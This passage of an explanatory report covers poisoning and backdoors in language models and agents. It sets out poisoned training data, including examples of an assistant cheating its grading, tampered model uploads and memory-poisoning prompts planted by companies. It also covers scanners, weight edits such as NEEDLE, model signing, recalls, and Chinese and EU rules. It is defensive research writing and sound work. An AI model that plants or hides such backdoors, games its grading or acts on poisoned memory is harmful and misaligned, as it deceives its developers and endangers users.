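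A third experiment in the paper involved misbehavior instead of German. The poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating the grading of its work under a prompt that told it to care only about passing. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same prompt, not far above the 4.3% for the model without this training. When four fifths of the examples were clean, the figure rose to 15.7% under that prompt but was only 4.5% under a normal one. Some developers use prompts like this because openly asking for bad behavior during training can keep it from appearing elsewhere, but the prompt could then become a trigger for that behavior.

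The researchers used small models and data they had constructed to show the effect. The result also conflicts with other findings. In the 250-document study, clean data made almost no difference, and in some earlier work it weakened the poison. But a developer could accidentally create this contrast by merging records of the same task from several suppliers, if one of them is dishonest.

### Tampering with a finished model

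An attacker can also change a model after training, without touching the developer's data. One way is to download a public model, fine-tune a backdoor into it and upload the result to a site where developers look for models. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that such models pass standard functional tests and may misbehave only under rare conditions. An intruder with access to a company's storage could also add a backdoor to the company's own copy of a model.

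The backdoor can then spread to products whose developers have never heard of the attacker. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, cites research in which backdoors in pretrained models survived later adaptation and carried over to new tasks. It adds that an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves, can lie dormant in the same way. Developers may share adapters separately from the models they modify.

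A model file can be dangerous even if its weights are harmless. Some formats, including Python's widely used pickle format, can contain code that runs as soon as a program opens the file, with all the rights of that program. This is conventional malware, and developers can avoid it by using a format that stores only numbers and labels, such as safetensors. However, the weights in a safetensors file can still contain a backdoor.

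### Poisoned memory

Memory poisoning does not change the model's weights. The harness saves a note based on hostile text and loads it in a later session, where the model treats the note as something the user once said.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) is a test that follows a planted instruction through these steps. It contains 155 long tasks in four subject areas, with each task spread over several sessions. It works with five memory systems, all of which were vulnerable. The effects varied considerably because the systems differ in what they save and how they look it up. The attacks became more effective when the researchers tailored the planted text to the memory system.

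A developer can't easily remove this weakness by adjusting the settings. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), an agent does better on long tasks if it saves a great deal and consults its notes often, but this also gives an attacker more openings. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that filters that check notes before the harness saves them become much less effective when the attack is more complicated than a single false entry, such as a note that does nothing until a particular situation arises.

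It is less clear how easily an outsider could do this. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticizes earlier experiments for giving the attacker direct access to the memory or to the user's account. In one study that did use hostile web pages, the agent had to save the same text hundreds of times before the attack worked, and a memory system that deletes duplicates would have prevented that.

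Companies have tried memory poisoning as a form of advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies that were meant to alter an assistant's memory. Many were behind buttons that offered to summarize a page. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were real businesses, including a security company. Ready-made tools for creating such buttons were freely available.

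The agent receives the prompt as if the user had typed it. A defense like FIDES, which separates the user's words from text the agent finds elsewhere, would probably treat the prompt as trusted unless the harness recorded that it came from a link.

Microsoft counted attempts but does not say how many of them changed an assistant's memory. Success varied by assistant and over time, and several previously reported methods no longer worked on Microsoft's own Copilot. The companies only wanted favorable recommendations, but a similar note in the memory of an agent that can spend money or install software could do more harm than biasing an answer. Users of most assistants can review saved entries and delete any they don't recognize.

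### Access, persistence and reach

| Point of entry | Access the attacker needs | How long the effect lasts | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text for pretraining | Pages that a developer collects | Through later clean training in some experiments, though not in all | Users of the model and of everything built on it |
| Task records | A role as a supplier of data | Until the developer replaces or repairs the model | Users of agents trained on the records |
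| The teacher's environment | Control of a page or tool that the teacher uses | Until the developer replaces or repairs the model | Users of agents trained on the records |
| Published or stored model | An upload that developers choose to use, or access to a company's storage | Through fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples | Users of every agent built on the model |
| Unsafe model file | The same | As long as the malware stays on the computer | Anyone who opens the file |
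| Agent memory | A text that the agent reads or a link that the user clicks | Until the entry expires or someone deletes it | Usually one user, or everyone who shares the memory |

Memory is the easiest of these for an outsider to reach, but each attack usually affects one person. Poisoned web text could affect millions of people, but the attacker has to act long before the model exists and can't be sure that a developer will collect the pages. Publishing a poisoned base model gives the attacker the most control over the result, if developers choose it over the original. The teacher's environment may be the most worrying entry point for agents in particular, because the attacker only needs to plant a web page, and the developer's own system then turns it into poisoned training data.

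The experiments on training data and weights all used models that researchers had poisoned themselves, so they show the effects of poisoning but can't show how often anyone has done it in practice. Reports from real use don't reliably show this either, because users of a model with a backdoor have nothing to report until the trigger appears. A false entry in an assistant's memory, however, can be found by looking through the memory, as Microsoft did in its demonstration.

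## Preventing, detecting and removing poisoning

Poisoning is easiest to deal with before training, when a developer can still delete suspicious documents. Nobody can reliably remove a document's effect from a finished model. After training, defenses have to find a hidden behavior without knowing its trigger, remove it without damaging the model, or limit the harm it can do.

### Sources and filters before training

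A provenance record for training data lists where each item came from, when the developer collected it and who changed it. If the record includes a hash of each item, the developer can tell whether a web page changed between review and training, but not whether its original content was trustworthy. The record helps most after the developer discovers poisoning and has to remove everything from one supplier and find out which models were trained on it. Sharif has proposed signed statements about training data in an Internet-Draft, which is not an adopted standard.

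Developers also filter data and remove duplicates. Removing duplicates stops an attacker from gaining influence by repeating one text, but not by writing 250 different ones.

Filters work well against obvious poison but can miss subtler kinds. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested one filter that looks for unusual words and another that has a language model judge the examples. Both caught every poisoned example used to plant a conventional backdoor. The researchers then tried short, ordinary-looking answers that taught a model to favor something, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. Neither filter flagged more than 6% of these, roughly the share it flagged in clean data.

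None of the 11 data-level defenses consistently stopped the attack. After training on the Catholicism data with a random tenth removed, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism in 64% of answers about its favorites. With a filter that had a full description of the attack, the figure was 66%. Having another model rewrite every answer reduced it only to 44%.

All the data in these training sets was poisoned, or half of it in a version with a trigger, and the attack's effect depended on the poisoned share. A developer can therefore weaken this attack by limiting how much data comes from any one supplier. That limit is much less effective against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, where the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share.

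Small doses of poison can also get past filters. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones, in which most filter settings found none of the poisoned examples and even the best missed more than half.

### Access and comparison during training

A training run saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive stages. Someone who can replace a checkpoint can poison the model without touching the training data. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* recommends access controls, checksums and encryption for the stored weights of a live model, and the same measures can protect checkpoints. The checksums need to be stored where an intruder with access to the checkpoints can't change them.

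A developer can also compare a training run with others that used trusted data. Bulut (2026) tested this in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* on a small model that writes code. The backdoor made the code contact a different web host from the one the user had named. A script compared the weights before and after fine-tuning, then listed the words most affected by the change and how often clean runs also affected them. A language model then read this one-page list and a short description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

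The detector flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the description said the change of host was intended, it flagged only one of the 47, so it was checking the change against the request. It missed all 48 backdoors in adapters and all 12 that altered a single character of the host name.

Bulut got better results with a simpler check, which ran the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks and listed the words that the fine-tuned model had become more likely to produce. Given this list, the language model detected 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Neither method was tested against an attacker who knew about it.

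Comparisons can also produce false alarms when a clean model was trained in an unusual way. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that wrongly flagged two of six clean models because their training had changed the weights in smaller steps. Adjusting for the overall size of the change removed both false alarms.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

A person who downloads a finished model usually has neither its training data nor any comparison runs. In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a scanner for this situation. It needs the model's files but no further training and no knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

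1. **Leak training data.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and generates text with 510 different settings. Models memorize some of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study often reproduced poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** The scanner groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in them, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA.
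3. **Score the candidates.** It places each fragment before a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects: whether the model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt, whether the output becomes more predictable, and whether it departs from the model's usual answer. It keeps the ten fragments with the strongest combined score.
4. **Test them.** It checks whether any of the ten makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical or, for a model that writes code, at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

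Part of a trigger often activates the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to recover all of it. In one model, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and five of the six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

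In two of the five fixed-sentence misses, the scanner failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text. In the other three, it selected part of the attacker's sentence instead of the trigger.

The scanner assumes less about the backdoor than most earlier methods, but it still depends partly on the behavior the backdoor causes. The researchers weighted the three effects differently for the two behaviors and used a different final test for each, so a backdoor that makes an agent send out a file might need another test.

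Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it can't examine a model available only through an online service. The researchers didn't test it on models that process images. The scanner largely doesn't cover triggers that depend on context, and an attacker could make partial triggers useless to it by training a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

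### Later searches for hidden behavior

The first step fails if the model doesn't repeat its poisoned data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried this step on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence that the model had memorized its poisoned data.

Their alternative is to train a second model to match the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the second model doesn't learn the hidden behavior. The two models then differ most on prompts at or near the trigger. For all eight backdoored models in the study, this method ranked prompts related to the trigger much higher than a random order would. The researchers also tried to train a backdoor that would evade the method, but they could hide it only by weakening it.

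However, the method produces a ranked list of prompts, and someone has to work out what they have in common. It also needs a test collection that includes prompts close to the trigger, and the researchers had deliberately added a few groups of such prompts to theirs.

A customer who can only send messages to a model has fewer options. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it to see whether it produces its own trigger. This happened in an average of 2.16% of rounds across six models, with false alarms in 0.17% of rounds on clean models. If these averages applied to every round independently, 100 rounds would expose a backdoor about 89% of the time and wrongly flag a clean model about 16% of the time, and more rounds would raise both rates.

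Triggers defined by meaning, such as a particular year, are harder to find than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers, already knowing what the backdoor did. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

### Why rare poisoning makes scanning hard

Suppose a website hosts 10,000 models, 10 of which are poisoned, and a scanner catches 95% of poisoned models but wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. On average, it will flag 9.5 poisoned models and about 100 clean ones, so fewer than 10 of its roughly 109 alarms will be correct.

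In general, if *r* is the share of models that are poisoned, *s* the share of those that the scanner catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*rs* / (*rs* + *f*(1 − *r*)).

When *r* is small, the false-alarm rate matters far more than a few extra points of detection. Catching all 10 poisoned models instead of 9.5 would barely change the result, but a lower false-alarm rate changes it a great deal:

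| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 10.0 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 1.0 | 90% |

Microsoft found no false alarms among 13 clean models, but that is too few to establish which row applies. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

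False alarms are less of a problem if someone can check them easily. Microsoft's scanner supplies a candidate trigger with each alarm, so an investigator can try it and see what the model does. Alarms are also more reliable when the models being scanned are already under suspicion. If one in 10 of those models is poisoned, about 91% of alarms from the same scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate are correct.

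### Removing a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024) showed that a backdoor could survive standard safety training. The study used three methods: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behavior and trains the model to avoid it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer in tests but kept the backdoor.

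Newer methods can do much better when the defender knows the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compared five methods on two models with about 4 billion parameters each. The table shows how often the trigger still worked afterward, averaged over six attacks.

| Method | Needs the trigger? | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
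| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning on good answers to prompts with the trigger | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| CROW, fine-tuning that makes the model's layers more consistent | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX, which suppresses suspicious parts and then fine-tunes | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| NEEDLE, a direct edit of the weights | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

CROW had a good result on Gemma, but it lowered the model's performance on ability tests by about 15% and made it give harmful answers more often. NEEDLE lowered performance by less than 1% on either model. It also completely removed a backdoor that inserted a secret key into generated code. Fine-tuning with the trigger left that backdoor working at least 84% of the time, perhaps because the training examples were mostly general instructions instead of code.

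NEEDLE relies on the finding that the trigger shifts the model's internal activity mostly in one direction. The researchers estimate this direction, *b*, by comparing activity with and without the trigger. They then change a weight matrix *W* to

*W*′ = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*) / ‖*u*‖²,

so that *b*ᵀ*W*′ = 0 and the matrix no longer writes anything in the backdoor's direction. If *u* were simply *b*, the edit would also weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, because the two directions overlap. NEEDLE therefore uses for *u* only the part of *b* that doesn't overlap with refusal. In one test on Gemma, the simple edit raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, while NEEDLE raised it by about 6.

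The method is least effective against backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests, since these refusals closely resemble the behavior it is meant to preserve. On Qwen, one such backdoor still worked 15.5% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) warns model editors that the internal features that respond to a trigger don't necessarily control the behavior that follows.

Finding the trigger is therefore the main obstacle. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes further training that gets a poisoned model to output its own trigger, which the defender can use for removal or filtering. But removing one trigger doesn't prove the model has no others.

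A developer can revert to a trusted version without knowing the trigger, but has to know when the poison entered. If it came from last month's fine-tuning data, the checkpoint from before that training may be clean. The developer then loses that month's improvements and has to repeat the training without the bad data. If the poison was in the pretraining data, every later version may contain it, and the only clean option is a different base model. For an agent with access to bank accounts or a company's code, reverting is usually safer than an edit that still fails a few percent of the time.

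### Signed models and safe file formats

A developer who has a trusted model still needs to deliver it unchanged. On April 4, 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool works with models of any size or format, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025).

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a signing tool that computes a hash of every file in a model and lists the hashes in a manifest. The publisher signs the manifest, and the user's computer checks it before loading the model. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025.

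A valid signature shows that a model's files haven't changed since the publisher signed them, so a model poisoned before signing still passes the check. The signature also covers only the exact files in the manifest. Many people run compressed models on their own computers. Compression stores a model's numbers less precisely, which changes the files, so the compressed copy needs its own signature from whoever made it.

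Users of signed models still need safe file formats such as safetensors, which keep out malware that would run when a program opens the model. They should also refuse any extra code that comes with the model. If a model is available only in an unsafe format, the user can convert it inside a sandbox that holds no private files or keys.

### Memory that can be rolled back

An agent's memory changes every day, so a signature made at installation can't protect it. The harness can instead record the source of each entry. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) stores who created an entry, how it arrived, how much the system trusted its creator at the time, and every later change.

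Agents often fail to repair a poisoned memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) gives the example of a supplier's document with payment details that are valid only until June 30. If the agent saves the details without the date, it may pay the wrong account in July. In 310 test cases, run on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model, the bad entry stayed in memory 84.2% of the time. When asked to repair its memory, the agent succeeded in 56.1% of the poisoned cases. A repair counted as a success only if the agent removed or corrected the bad entry and kept all the good ones that the test required.

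*memorywire* (2026) concludes that records of origin and rollback repair an agent's poisoned memory better than a search for unusual content. It compares seven ways to clean a memory that contains 30 poisoned entries, using a score that gives zero both for doing nothing and for deleting everything. Removing entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. No automatic method could handle a bad instruction inside an otherwise true entry from a trusted source, and the system sets such entries aside for a person to review.

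*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) suggests rating the trustworthiness of each memory entry's source and content separately and using the lower rating, so that confident wording can't make up for a doubtful source. But an attacker can also compromise a trusted source. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that if an attacker takes over a plugin that is allowed to write to memory, the plugin's false entries will carry valid signatures.

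A complete rollback restores the agent's whole memory to an earlier date and erases everything the agent has learned since. OWASP recommends keeping an unalterable log of memory changes, so that an investigator can reconstruct the memory at any point and find when the poison entered. The cleanup also has to cover summaries and other copies. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that leftover copies can bring the poison back.

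### Limiting a backdoor nobody has found

Some poisoned models will pass every check, so one response is to watch for the trigger during use. *LoRAScan* (2026), a detector for backdoors in adapters, rejected 98.5% of inputs with a trigger and accepted 96.6% of clean ones. This may be good enough for a chatbot. But if an agent makes 100 separate calls to the model during a task, and each has a 3.4% chance of being wrongly rejected, about 97% of harmless tasks will have at least one call wrongly rejected.

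Defenders can monitor an agent's actions without knowing the backdoor's trigger. A program outside the agent can record each tool request and raise an alarm at suspicious ones, such as a connection to an unfamiliar address. The guardrail models that Boisvert and colleagues tested did little against their backdoors, so exact rules about recipients and addresses are a better basis for monitoring than another model's judgment. *MemLineage* (2026) applies a similar rule to memory by blocking sensitive actions justified by an untrusted entry.

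Limited permissions help against backdoors because a backdoor can change which requests the model produces, but not which ones the operating system or an outside service will carry out. Suppose a hidden trigger makes a coding agent try to upload the user's private keys. If the agent runs in a sandbox that contains no keys and can reach only the company's code server, the upload fails even if nobody knows about the backdoor. The failed attempt may also be the first sign that something is wrong with the model.

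The agent could still insert a security hole into the code it is allowed to edit, so a person needs to review its work.

### Recalling a poisoned model

Microsoft's scanner detects backdoors but doesn't repair them, so the main remedy for a flagged model is to discard it, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. Discarding a widely used model takes several steps:

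1. **Stop the agents that use it.** Their operators should halt running tasks and save the logs before changing anything else.
2. **Withdraw the model.** The publisher should remove the files and announce their hashes, because copies will remain on other sites and their signatures will still check out. If the attacker had access to the signing key, the publisher also has to revoke the key and sign its clean models again with a new one.
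3. **Trace what came from it.** *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback should cover everything derived from the bad item, including merged models and summaries. For a poisoned model, that also includes fine-tuned versions and any training data it generated.
4. **Cancel the agents' keys.** Operators should replace every password and key that an affected agent could read, and check the logs for what it did with them.
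5. **Clean up and replace it.** Operators should remove the memory entries that the agent wrote while it used the model, then install a trusted version with new, narrower keys.

The third step depends on records made long before the recall. A company that didn't record which base model its agents used can't tell whether the announcement applies to it. The publisher should also keep one isolated copy of the poisoned model after deleting the rest, so that investigators can search it for other triggers.

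## What laws and standards require

Most of the defenses described so far are optional. A developer can release an agent that runs without a sandbox, or train a model on unchecked data, and may break no AI law. China, the European Union and the United States have all published documents about these risks, but many are only advisory.

### China's Implementation Opinions

On May 8, 2026, China's Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator), National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) and Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Much of the document promotes agents, suggesting 19 areas of use, from farming to the courts. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation.

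Item 6 divides decisions into three classes:

- decisions that only the user may make
- decisions that the agent may make if the user authorizes them
- decisions that the agent may make by itself

Users keep the right to know about and overrule decisions the agent makes on its own, and the agent must stay within what the user authorized. However, the Opinions don't assign particular actions to classes, so they leave open the questions Geopolitechs raises about whether an agent may make payments, delete files or email customers.

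The security provisions mostly call for further work, and neither item 8 nor item 9 sets a test that an agent has to pass. Item 8 calls for research on permission management and for better protection against data poisoning, privacy leaks and tampering with algorithms. Item 9, on the supply chain, calls for security standards from development to maintenance, closer management of extension tools and of access to models, and a system for sharing warnings.

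Item 11 sets up two tiers of oversight. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where companies may use agents, and can require registration, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, regulators rely mainly on companies' own assessments, reports to the authorities and the rules of online platforms. The tier depends on the sector and likely impact, and Item 11 doesn't mention the agent's permissions. An office agent with full command-line access could fall into the lighter tier, even though it can delete all of its user's files.

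### Whether the Opinions are binding

The Opinions do not by themselves impose the strict testing and certification that Geopolitechs expects for agents in finance, healthcare and government, though these may well follow. They contain no penalties and no date on which duties begin, and regulators still have to choose the sensitive uses and act under existing laws. In the official question-and-answer, a Cyberspace Administration official describes the work on permissions as guidance for product development and says the agencies will now improve the supporting policies. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), which the government republished on its website, calls the document "guidelines".

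China's Administrative Penalty Law allows only laws, regulations and formal rules to create penalties, so a regulator can't fine a company just for ignoring the three classes of decision. It can still enforce the existing laws on cybersecurity and personal information, and the Opinions indicate what it is likely to look for. A binding AI law may follow. According to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a commentary on the Opinions, the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 called for faster work on one.

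Six months later, on November 6, 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced additional licensing requirements for phones, tablets and wearables that come with an agent installed. Phones and similar devices already needed a license to connect to China's networks. According to National Business Daily, manufacturers must verify during license testing that the agent works properly with the device, and must assess the risk of fraud. If a device changes significantly after it is licensed, the manufacturer must report the change and have the device tested again.

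The ministry also wants each agent to carry a unique identity code based on China's national standards for connecting agents. In June, Cao reported on the first of these standards in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (2026). Developers must list compatible devices in the product's settings, according to 东方财富网's *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* (2026). Manufacturers need an expert-reviewed plan before they add or upgrade an agent on phones already in use.

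These requirements have more force than the Opinions because a manufacturer needs the license to sell its phones. But they are aimed at devices with a pre-installed agent, so they probably don't apply to someone who installs OpenClaw on a laptop.

### The industry alliance's guide to OpenClaw

China's AI industry alliance, AIIA, published a guide in April 2026 for people and companies that use OpenClaw or similar agents. A research institute under the industry ministry wrote it with Tencent Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and other companies, some of which sell such agents. The guide is voluntary, but it is far more specific than the Opinions and ends with a self-inspection checklist.

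The guide gives separate duties to the supplier of an agent and to its user:

| Stage | Supplier | User |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Turns high-risk tools off by default, isolates the agent and limits what its memory stores | Checks that permissions match the task and that nobody shares accounts or stores keys in plaintext |
| Use | Announces security updates, offers a way back to the old version and reports flaws to a national database | Reviews permissions monthly or quarterly, and confirms money transfers and deletions of important files |
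| Retirement | Stops every process and deletes the cloud resources | Exports needed data, cancels all keys and keeps important logs for at least six months |

Under the guide, the user should also try a canceled key and confirm that the service rejects it. The six-month period matches the minimum for keeping network logs under China's Cybersecurity Law, so many companies are already legally required to follow that part of the guide.

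The advice on poisoning is weaker. AIIA warns about poisoned material that an agent retrieves, and asks suppliers to check where a model came from and assess the security of fine-tuned versions. It doesn't explain how to check models for backdoors.

### Does an agent need the app's consent?

The guide treats permissions as a matter between the agent's supplier and its user, but when an agent operates a third party's app, that app's developer is also involved. Under the principle that Chinese commentators call dual permission, the agent needs consent from both the user and the developer. This became a public dispute when the Doubao phone's assistant tapped through other companies' apps with only the user's authorization.

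The best argument for dual permission is that a user can't consent on behalf of everyone an agent affects. Banks couldn't tell the Doubao assistant's taps from their customers', and friends in a group chat never agreed to let an agent read their messages. A 2016 Beijing court ruling offers some support. It held that the networking app Maimai needed permission from the social network Weibo, as well as users' consent, to obtain users' data through Weibo's interface. But that case involved one company collecting data from another, which is rather different from an agent booking a table for its user.

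The best argument against requiring the app developer's consent as well as the user's is that the user could do the same things by hand. If she may order food herself, the developer loses little security when software she chose orders it for her. Requiring a second consent would also let the developers of the largest apps decide which agents succeed, since they could block a rival's agent and admit their own. A security risk might justify extra checks on an agent, but it is a poor reason to let developers block agents without explanation.

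Identity codes could solve part of this problem. A bank that can recognize an agent can ask the customer to confirm a transfer in person instead of banning agents altogether. But the codes don't protect friends whose messages an agent reads in a group chat, so the case for requiring a second consent is stronger when an agent reads other people's data than when it orders lunch.

After the Doubao phone's release, industry contacts in Beijing told a contributor to Lawfare that regulators were watching how people used the phone before deciding whether to intervene. Guidelines that an industry committee published on launch day already opposed agents that get around an app's verification. The November notice goes further, because the ministry will encourage app developers to declare whether they accept requests from agents. That gives developers a recognized way to refuse, which favors dual permission.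 But the official announcement doesn't mention a penalty for an agent that ignores a refusal, or any limit on developers' reasons for refusing.

Companies on both sides have also signed voluntary agreements. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) describes a July agreement on personal information. In November, 20 organizations including Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei and Xiaomi promised to improve compatibility between agents and to protect users, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). These promises are too general to require Tencent to open WeChat to anyone.

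### The European decision on Android

The European Union approaches the same problem through competition law. The Digital Markets Act regulates very large platforms, and Article 6(7) requires Google to give other companies the same access to Android's features that its own services have. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission decided how this requirement applies to AI assistants.

About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that Google's assistant, Gemini, has almost exclusive use of many features an assistant needs, such as acting in other apps. Without that access, a rival assistant could be unable to order a taxi through an app, even if its model were better.

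Google must open 11 features without charge, on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own. They fall into four groups:

- **Starting the assistant**, by holding the home button or saying a wake word
- **Reading the user's situation**, from apps' stored data, the screen, the camera and the microphone
- **Acting**, through functions that apps offer, through system settings or by operating an app's screen in a separate virtual window
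- **Using the phone's resources**, including AI models on the device and the ability to run in the background

The user can decide which features an assistant may access. Google may also require an assistant to meet privacy, security and integrity standards before it can use five sensitive features: screen automation, functions inside apps, system settings, apps' stored data and suggestions based on the user's situation. Google and independent certifiers will check whether an assistant qualifies, and Google may not add commercial conditions.

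| Deadline | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| February 1, 2027 | Publish draft terms for certification |
| May 1, 2027 | Publish the final terms and start accepting applications, with a decision on each within four weeks |
| August 1, 2027 | Open the features in Android 18 |
| August 1, 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, in Android 19 |

The decision is legally binding, though Google can challenge it in court. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that this type of procedure can't lead to a fine. The Commission would have to open a separate investigation if Google failed to comply.

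The decision is also relevant to the Chinese dispute. A rival assistant may use an app's functions and stored data only if both the app and the user have chosen to share them, which amounts to dual permission. For screen automation, the Commission mentions only the user's consent in its explanation. An agent might therefore still operate an app through the screen even if the developer offers no functions to agents.

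### Security objections to the decision

Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* argues that assistants already have safe access to Android because phone manufacturers vet them, and that the decision removes this safeguard. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, make the case in more detail for Google's Android security team. They have three main complaints:

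1. Continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen is outside the certification scheme, so Google must offer it to any app.
2. Users must have a way to bypass certification, and a scammer could talk them into using it.
3. Independent certifiers could approve an assistant without oversight from Google or the phone's manufacturer.

The first complaint is the most serious, because an app that can listen and watch all day could be extremely useful to a thief. It seems odd that changing the screen's brightness can require certification when this access doesn't. The Commission replies that rivals get this access under the same rules on consent and awareness as Google. Those rules protect users less well when they don't know the company asking for consent.

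There is also some evidence for the second complaint. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command, so a warning screen may not stop many people. But even if the new route were closed, Android users could still give an app control of the screen by turning on its accessibility service.

The third complaint looks overstated. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the measures, Google approves the certifiers and can revoke a certification. It can also temporarily suspend an assistant when it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm. Google wants the final say over every approval, and that would let it choose which rivals may compete.

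Twelve outside security specialists signed Google's post in support of its call for the Commission to consult experts, though they may not agree with every objection. Several work for companies that test or certify products. Apple (2026), which must open its own system under the same law, had told the Commission in May that the draft measures would create "unjustifiable privacy and security risks".

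Wolters Kluwer makes the opposite criticism of the decision. The five restricted features are almost exactly the ones a rival needs most, and the criteria for them are vague. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which no simple test can verify. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission insisted that the platform's owner must not choose who benefits. Google will also publish fewer progress reports than the April draft required, so competitors will find it harder to notice delays.

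Both criticisms could be right. Google could use strict certification to keep out a safe competitor, while an unsafe app gets access to the microphone without being certified. The draft terms due in February 2027 should show how Google intends to interpret the criteria.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The Android decision concerns access and barely covers poisoning, which the EU's AI Act addresses explicitly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control several kinds of attack. These include data poisoning, defined as manipulation of the training data, and model poisoning, defined as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. The article also covers inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

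The article defines model poisoning more narrowly than most security researchers do. The definition covers tampering with components used in training, so it excludes an intruder who changes a finished model on a company's server. The article's general duty to resist outsiders who try to alter a system would probably apply instead. Prompt injection fits reasonably well under inputs designed to make a model err, but the article doesn't mention an agent's memory or add-ons.

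Most agents are not high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. The category covers listed uses, such as ranking job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan, and safety components of regulated products such as elevators. A coding agent with access to a programmer's whole computer normally falls outside it. But a company that adapts a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, and must then meet the requirements of Article 15 itself.

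These duties don't apply yet. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to protect those models and the systems that hold them. This duty should make models harder to steal or alter, but it includes no specific rule about poisoned training data.

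### American guidance and OWASP's lists

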